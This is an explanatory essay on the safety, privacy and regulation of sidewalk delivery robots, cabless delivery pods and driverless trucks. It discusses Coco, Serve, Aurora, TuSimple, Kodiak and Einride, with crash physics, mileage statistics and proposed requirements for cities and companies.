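Some failures involve more than one robot. A Serve robot and a Coco robot each shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago within a week of each other in early 2026. Coco said its collision was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. The two companies use different robots, so the most likely common cause is the glass, which cameras and laser sensors can easily miss. In late August, several Coco robots crowded one Chicago sidewalk after a deployment error made them reroute at once, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

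### Cameras on the footpath

A delivery robot needs cameras to find its way, so it also films people who never agreed to it. Two class actions in Chicago accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*, from October 2026. Even if the allegations are false, it is hard to get consent from pedestrians. Customers can accept a privacy policy in the app, but pedestrians have usually passed the robot before they could read one.

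Deleting the footage quickly would protect privacy, but it could destroy an injured person's best evidence. Coco and Serve say they review video when somebody reports a safety problem. A sensible rule would delete ordinary footage within days, keep footage from the minutes around any reported incident, and let anyone injured see it. Cities have a conflict of interest too. The City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* asks companies not to collect information that identifies residents, but invites them to gather data on the condition of the city's streets.

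### Road vehicles with nobody to protect

A road delivery vehicle is heavy and fast enough to kill, but nobody is inside it. Neolix's pods, which carry parcels on Chinese roads, have no cab, so their designers can leave out seats, seat belts and the stiff structure that protects people in a car. Replacing a van with a pod also takes a driver out of danger.

The lower weight helps people in other vehicles more than it helps pedestrians. If a vehicle of mass M hits something of mass m that is standing still, and the two move off together, their speed afterwards is

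u = v × M / (M + m)

At 40 km/h, a 2.2-tonne robotaxi would push a stationary 1.5-tonne car to about 24 km/h, and a 1,361 kg pod would push it to about 19 km/h. But the robotaxi would push a 70 kg pedestrian to 38.8 km/h and the pod would push the same person to 38.0 km/h, because both vehicles are so much heavier than the person that the difference between their masses hardly matters.

A soft front makes more difference. If a bumper gives way by 10 cm while bringing a person up to 38 km/h, the person undergoes an average acceleration of about 57 times gravity. If it gives way by 30 cm, the average drops to about 19 times gravity. A carmaker has to keep the front stiff enough to protect the car's occupants in other crashes, but a delivery pod carries only groceries. Nuro also designed a later pod with an external airbag.

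An empty vehicle can also swerve into a wall or a parked car to avoid hitting a person. This is of limited use because the vehicle has to be sure that nobody is standing by the wall or sitting in the car. Unlike a bus with standing passengers, it can brake as hard as its tyres allow without injuring anyone on board, although a driver close behind may then run into it.

The simplest way to take advantage of the empty cabin is to drive slowly, since no passenger is in a hurry. Suppose a child runs out 8 m ahead of a pod that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 40 km/h, the pod hits the child at about 34 km/h. At 25 km/h, it stops a metre short. But impatient drivers may overtake a slow pod dangerously, so low speeds suit residential streets better than main roads.

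Like an empty robotaxi, a delivery pod has better-looking injury figures because nobody is aboard to be hurt. A fair comparison with human drivers therefore counts only injuries to people outside the vehicle. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have about 0.74 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists per million miles. By the rule of three, a pod fleet on similar American streets would need to drive about four million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. A Chinese fleet would need a Chinese benchmark.

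Robotaxi passengers also help companies notice bad driving by complaining when the car brakes oddly or frightens them. A delivery pod has no passengers to complain. If one regularly passes too close to cyclists, its customers still get their parcels on time, and the company may hear about it only if a cyclist reports it. Regulators should therefore ask pod operators to report near misses and close passes as well as crashes.

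### Do the robots replace car trips?

Operators of sidewalk robots reply that their machines take cars off the road. Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* reports that Jonas Pierce of Coco told the council in Culver City, California, that it makes no sense to use "a two-ton car to deliver a one-pound burrito". CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports that Serve's expansion there in December 2026 offers "car-free" delivery to more than 48,000 residents.

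This argument is serious because delivery cars also endanger people who ordered nothing, and they idle and stop in cycle lanes. For each mile a robot travels, a car might drive three, including the trip to the restaurant. At San Francisco's rate for human drivers, that would cause about 20 injury crashes per million deliveries, compared with 33 injuries from the robots if Chicago's single case were typical. An estimate based on one case is so uncertain that the robots could be much safer than cars or much more dangerous. The car trips would kill or seriously injure someone about 0.6 times per million deliveries, and a robot moving at walking pace probably does so much less often.

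But the saving depends on what the robot replaces. It halves if half the orders would otherwise have gone by bicycle or on foot, or would not have been placed because the customer would have cooked. Boston considers the question open and wants its trials to measure how much carbon robots save. Delivery apps could help because they know which vehicles carried similar orders before the robots arrived, and cities could make sharing that data a condition of a permit.

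Even when delivery robots replace cars, the people they obstruct may not benefit. Fewer cars make crossing the road safer for nearly all pedestrians, including wheelchair users, but that doesn't help someone who has crossed and can't get up the ramp because a robot is blocking it. Replacing cars therefore justifies allowing robots, but not letting them block the footpath, which companies can prevent while still replacing cars.

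The argument is weaker for road pods, since a pod that replaces a van is still a vehicle on the same street. Its benefit to bystanders has to come from better driving, lower speeds and a softer front.

### What cities should require

| Requirement for sidewalk robots | Reason | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Walking pace near people, at most 5 mph elsewhere | Faster impacts can seriously injure a child | A fall can injure at any speed |
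| A maximum width, and no waiting on ramps | Wheelchair users need room to pass | Bins and parked bicycles may already narrow the path |
| Right of way for pedestrians | They did not choose to meet the robot | A robot that gives way by stopping can still block them |
| A contact number that people can see and find by touch | Anyone affected can reach the operator | Complaints may go no further than the company |
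| Limits on footage | Passers-by cannot opt out | Deletion can destroy evidence |
| City permission with an end date | Individuals cannot refuse the service | State law may override the city |

Width matters because limits on weight and speed don't stop a robot from blocking a footpath. On a footpath 1.5 m wide, a 55 cm robot leaves enough room for most wheelchairs, but a 90 cm one does not.

For a delivery robot, giving way has to mean moving aside. The Miami Herald reports that Florida gives the robots the same rights as pedestrians, and quotes a Coral Gables critic who says they straddle the centre of even wide footpaths. If a robot and a wheelchair user have equal rights on a narrow path, neither has to back up, even though only the robot can do so without pain.

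Gordon-Washington's case suggests that a number on the robot isn't enough. Complaints should also go to one city office, which publishes the totals by company. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center raises standard incident procedures and limits on how long companies keep private data as possible measures, but warns that their effect will depend on consistent enforcement.

Pedestrians can't each agree to meet a delivery robot, so a city has to consent for them. Boston's conditions are a good model. Companies start with no more than 12 robots, each weighing at most 150 pounds with its cargo, and keep them off the streets between midnight and 5 a.m. and during snow emergencies. The city consulted its disability commission and asked children at library workshops how robots should behave. An end date is also useful because it makes companies show why they should stay. Culver City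 approved a one-year trial in August 2026, and Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it.

A vote can still overlook the people at greatest risk, since wheelchair users and blind pedestrians are a small minority. Toronto's ban came after its accessibility committee asked for restrictions (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). Cities should give such committees a formal say before a trial starts. In Glendale, California, robots were already common when the council voted 3–2 to halt them until it learned who operated them and how they affected residents (Restaurant Business, *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*). Florida cities can't do that, because state law stops them from banning the robots or capping their number.

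## Who has to trust a driverless truck when nobody rides in it?

A driverless truck has no passenger who might refuse to get in, but the businesses that build it, fill it with goods and insure it can still stop it by refusing to take part. They mostly risk money, while the people driving beside it risk their lives without being asked whether they trust it.

| Party | What it can lose | What it can check | How it can refuse |
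|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers sharing the highway | Their lives | Almost nothing | Take another road |
| Truck maker | Its reputation, and damages if a part fails | Its own vehicle and joint tests | Withhold trucks or set conditions |
| Shipper or haulage firm | Freight, time, customers | Delivery records, data from the truck | Use a human driver |
| Insurer | The cost of claims | Whatever data it can get by contract | Raise the price or decline cover |
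| Roadside inspector | The means to catch unsafe trucks | Brakes, tyres, lights, papers | Order the truck off the road |
| Human trucker | A job, and safety on the road | What is visible from the next cab | Protest or go to court |

### Why a truck can't simply pull over

American trucks are about 2.6 m wide and the shoulder of an interstate is usually about 3 m, so a truck parked on the shoulder has about 40 cm to spare, while a car has more than a metre. On a bridge or beside road works there may be no shoulder.

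Getting to the shoulder is slow too. A truck braking gently from 105 km/h covers nearly 300 m, and if it starts in a middle lane, it needs a gap in the next lane long enough for its length of about 22 m. After stopping, a loaded truck may need a minute to get back up to speed. A robotaxi that pulls over for a plastic bag on a city street loses a few seconds, but a truck that does so on a highway adds two risky manoeuvres to its trip, pulling over and merging back into traffic.

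Stopping in the lane is worse. Suppose a car comes round a bend at 120 km/h and its driver first sees the stationary truck from 100 m away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car hits the trailer at about 73 km/h.

Braking can also cause a crash. When a front tyre bursts, the truck pulls to one side, and the standard advice to truckers is to hold the wheel straight, stay off the brake and let the truck slow down on its own. On a wet road, hard braking can lock the tractor's wheels, and the trailer then pushes the tractor round until the two fold together. This is called a jackknife, and antilock brakes have made it rarer. Software may well handle both emergencies better than a startled human because it reacts faster, but a general rule to brake when in doubt would be wrong in both.

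A shifting load is harder to deal with because the cameras on the cab can't see it. A truck starts to tip over on a bend when

v² / r > g × (w − s) / h

where v is its speed, r is the radius of the bend, w is half the distance between its left and right wheels, h is the height of its centre of mass, and s is how far that centre has moved sideways. With w at 0.95 m and h at 2.3 m, a truck with a well-placed load tips on a 100 m ramp at about 72 km/h. If loose pallets move the centre of mass by 20 cm, it tips at about 64 km/h. (Real trucks tip a little sooner, because the suspension leans.) An experienced driver may feel the trailer lean and slow down. A driving system needs sensors in the trailer to notice, and trailers often belong to the customer and may not have them. Otherwise it should take every ramp slowly enough for a badly packed load.

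At road works, lanes narrow, the shoulder disappears and people stand behind the cones. Waymo's cars stopped driving on freeways because of such places. Aurora promised in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its next software release would handle heavier rain and the "full spectrum of complex construction scenarios" on its routes, so its trucks had apparently been running for a year without clearance for the hardest road works. Aurora was also about to fit a laser sensor with a range of one kilometre, which gives a truck at 65 mph about 34 seconds' notice. That is a real advantage on a straight desert road but not much help at a bend or behind another truck.

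### Aurora's record

Aurora's driverless mileage grew quickly after its launch in spring 2025.

| Date | Driverless miles so far | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,200 | Dallas to Houston |
| September 2025 | 50,000 | Night driving, from July |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | Fort Worth to El Paso, dust storms |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | Routes into Arizona |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | Dallas to Laredo |

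Apart from the launch figure, the totals come from Aurora's own *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and its letter of May 2026. By June the total was 440,000, according to Paxton. The network had grown to 12 routes by May, apparently including those between Dallas and Oklahoma City, where a human still supervised.

Nearly all of the 440,000 driverless miles had a person aboard, because an observer rode in the cab from mid-May 2025 and trucks without one began work only in July 2026. The observer never drove but could report a smell of smoke, so these miles are slightly weaker evidence about empty trucks.

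On 29 July 2026, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the company had 25 trucks in operation, only a handful of them the new model, and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The target was possible but tight, because Aurora (2026) expected its contractor Roush, which fits the driving system to the trucks, to reach a rate of 1,000 a year in October. Adding 175 trucks at that rate takes about nine weeks.

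Aurora reports no collisions "attributed" to its system, which leaves open collisions attributed to other causes. Even a record with no collisions at all would be weak evidence of safety so far, because Aurora has driven only 440,000 miles. At the interstate benchmark of 1.10 crashes per million miles, human truckers would average about half a crash over that distance and would have none about 60% of the time. By the rule of three, a crash-free record over 440,000 miles is compatible with a crash rate up to six times the human benchmark.

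### TuSimple's crash near Tucson

It also matters who decides what caused a crash. On 6 April 2022, a truck with a driving system from TuSimple, a San Diego company, suddenly swerved left on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver was aboard, and the truck struck no other vehicle.

That August, The Wall Street Journal, which had seen the company's internal report, wrote that the system had carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error, because somebody in the cab had not restarted the system properly before switching it on.

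Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University disputed that, arguing that the system should have refused to switch on in that state, ignored any command more than a fraction of a second old, and never turned so sharply at highway speed. Their argument was better, because a truck at 65 mph covers 2.7 miles in two and a half minutes, so a command that old has nothing to do with the road in front of it. Somebody did make a mistake, but the design that let one missed restart send a truck across a highway is the more serious fault because a whole fleet shares it, just as Waymo's fleet shared the fault involving school buses. TuSimple seems to have accepted part of this, since it added an automatic check afterwards.

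If TuSimple's explanation had stood, the company could have reported the crash as human error and still claimed that its system had caused no crashes. People who share the road with these trucks need the full list of crashes, with causes assigned by someone outside the company.

### Paccar's observer

Paccar, the parent company of Peterbilt and Kenworth, stopped Aurora from running trucks with empty cabs by asking it to put an observer on board. No crash or regulator's order prompted the request. Aurora agreed, although Urmson maintained that the trucks didn't need an observer (TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025)). Aurora had little choice because its first driverless fleet used Paccar's trucks. Urmson said at the time that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the truck itself.

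Paccar's caution made commercial sense even if the risk was small. It makes its money from ordinary trucks, and a photograph of a wrecked driverless Peterbilt would hurt that business whichever part had failed. Paccar also had much less to gain than Aurora from being first.

Fourteen months later Aurora got around this by using International tractors that Roush converts. The new hardware is cheaper and is designed to last a million miles, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that the company still had no immediate plans to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, even though it is working with Aurora on the next generation. Volvo, which builds trucks with Aurora's system on its own production line, plans to run them without drivers from early 2027.

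A partner's distrust can therefore delay a launch by a year, but only while the company has no other supplier. When Aurora proceeded without its partner, it removed the observer but also gave up the review of a truck maker that had its own reasons to be careful. Independent engineers could review converted trucks instead.

### Slower ways to start

Kodiak began away from the highway. Since December 2024, its trucks have hauled sand without drivers for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). Aurora's 440,000 miles would take only about 7,300 hours at 60 mph. Kodiak's hours are good evidence that its trucks can work for long periods with no driver to look after them. But the trucks were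 moving at low speed, so the hours are little evidence of how they would handle a car that cuts in at 65 mph.

Kodiak planned to start driverless hauls for IKEA before the end of 2026 on Interstate 45, the highway where Aurora began. It still used safety drivers for J.B. Hunt, Werner and other customers. Kodiak AI (2026) put its safety case at 93% ready in September, and the figure reached 99% by the end of October. The company says it will not launch until the case is complete. The percentage measures how much of the paperwork and testing is finished, not how safe the truck is, and the remaining 1% could cover a serious hazard such as a burst tyre.

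In December Kodiak also published an updated safety self-assessment, its first since 2020, when the company had ten trucks (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks*). Companies write these documents themselves, and no regulator approves them.

Einride, a Swedish company, started by limiting the harm its truck could do. Reuters reported in May 2019 that its electric truck, which has no cab, had begun daily runs for the logistics company DB Schenker in Jönköping. The permit covered a short stretch of public road between a warehouse and a terminal, at no more than 5 km/h. The truck weighed 26 tonnes fully loaded, but at that speed it had about 25,000 joules of kinetic energy, less than a third as much as a small delivery pod at 40 km/h, and could stop in little more than a metre. People nearby don't need much evidence to accept a truck that slow,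 but it is useful only for very short trips.

### What contracts and insurance can do

CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) describes two ways Aurora sells its driving. Under "transportation as a service", Aurora holds the operating authority (the federal licence to haul freight), controls the trucks and carries the insurance, and aims to earn over $2 a mile. Under "driver as a service", the customer buys and runs the trucks and subscribes to the driving system for more than $0.85 a mile. Aurora plans to start moving customers to the subscription in 2027.

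A haulage firm that owns driverless trucks needs much better grounds for trust than a shipper that buys the full service. The shipper risks a load and some time, but the haulage firm's name is on the truck when it hits a car. Hirschbach Motor Lines, which signed a preliminary agreement for 500 trucks in April 2026, will be the first large example of such an owner.

Such a firm can protect itself quite well. It can make Aurora liable for crashes that the software causes, start with one route, and require live data on speed, hard braking and tyre pressure (telematics) from every truck. It also has to consider whether Aurora will survive. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, though it had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments. If Aurora fails, the firm will need drivers for its 500 trucks again.

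Inspectors need a substitute for the driver, who normally hands over the papers and works the brakes and lights while the inspector looks underneath. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which sets inspection standards in North America, has designed a procedure for driverless trucks. Trained staff inspect the truck before it leaves and every 24 hours on the road, and it must have no defects when it sets off. The truck sends the result to officers electronically as it passes. The standard is stricter than for an ordinary truck, but the haulage firm's own staff do the checks. In spring 2026, Aurora began testing its trucks at weigh stations with a human supervising.

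Inspection probably protects a family in the next lane the most, because worn truck brakes kill people in cars. Contracts do little for the family, because if Aurora breaks one, it owes money to the customer, who also gets the truck's data. In its May letter, Aurora reported "100% on-time performance", which doesn't help the family, beside its crash record.

Insurers come closest to representing outsiders, since they pay when a truck injures somebody and can charge more for fleets with worse records. But federal law requires an ordinary freight company to carry only $750,000 of liability cover, an amount that dates from the 1980s, and a crash that kills a family can cost far more. Insurers also have very little data for pricing a fleet this new.

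Aurora offers the public live video from its trucks. By late 2025 people had watched more than 6,000 hours of it, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025). The video is a friendly gesture, but it's a poor test of safety because even a truck that crashed ten times as often as human truckers would drive about 1,500 hours between crashes.

### Tired drivers and a short record

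The safety argument for driverless trucks is largely that driving systems don't get tired as human drivers do. Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or nearly 17 hours at 60 mph. Under the 11-hour driving limit, a lone driver has to stop on the way for ten hours' rest, and may be tired well before that.

How much this helps depends on how many crashes tiredness causes. The federal Large Truck Crash Causation Study, which examined serious crashes from 2001 to 2003, classified 13% of the truck drivers as fatigued. If a driverless truck prevented all of those crashes and otherwise drove as well as a human, crashes would fall by about 13%. If it had 15% more of the other crashes, that gain would disappear (0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1). The benefit could be larger because software doesn't drink, text or speed to make up time, but Aurora's mileage is too low to confirm that.

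Truckers have objections to driverless trucks that crash rates won't settle. Drivers notice when a load has moved, and they stop to help at other people's crashes. Truckers also dispute the usual business case. Paxton writes that haulage firms find it ever harder to hire drivers, but the truckers' association OOIDA has long replied that firms lose drivers through poor pay and conditions. Richard Stocking, chief executive of Hirschbach, expects the system to take the longer, less desirable routes and give the company's drivers more flexibility. That would suit drivers who want to be home at night, if firms still employ as many drivers.

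The shortage of evidence may not last. Two hundred trucks that each drive 200,000 miles a year would take about 11 weeks to cover the 8.3 million miles needed to compare injuries, though comparing deaths would still take years. Aurora would lose little by holding its fleet at about 200 until the injury figures are in, and the pause is more important because production is 1,000 trucks a year.

### What truck companies should do

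Business partners can look after themselves by asking for data, liability terms and a slow start. Other road users have no contract, so companies should give them the following without being asked:

- A public list of every crash and every stop in a live lane, whoever was at fault, with miles driven with nobody aboard counted separately.
- An outside investigator to assign the cause of each crash.
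- Track tests of a burst front tyre, hard braking on a wet road with an empty trailer, and a shifted load on a ramp, with the truck maker or independent engineers watching, before the observer leaves the cab.
- Recovery crews close enough to reach a stranded truck quickly, and a phone number on the trailer that reaches a person.
- Insurance well above the federal minimum.

Companies have little commercial reason to publish their crashes, and federal rules for operating driverless trucks are still in draft. Large shippers could act sooner. IKEA, for example, could make the public crash list a condition of its contract with Kodiak, and it has a reason to, because many of the people driving beside those trucks are its customers.
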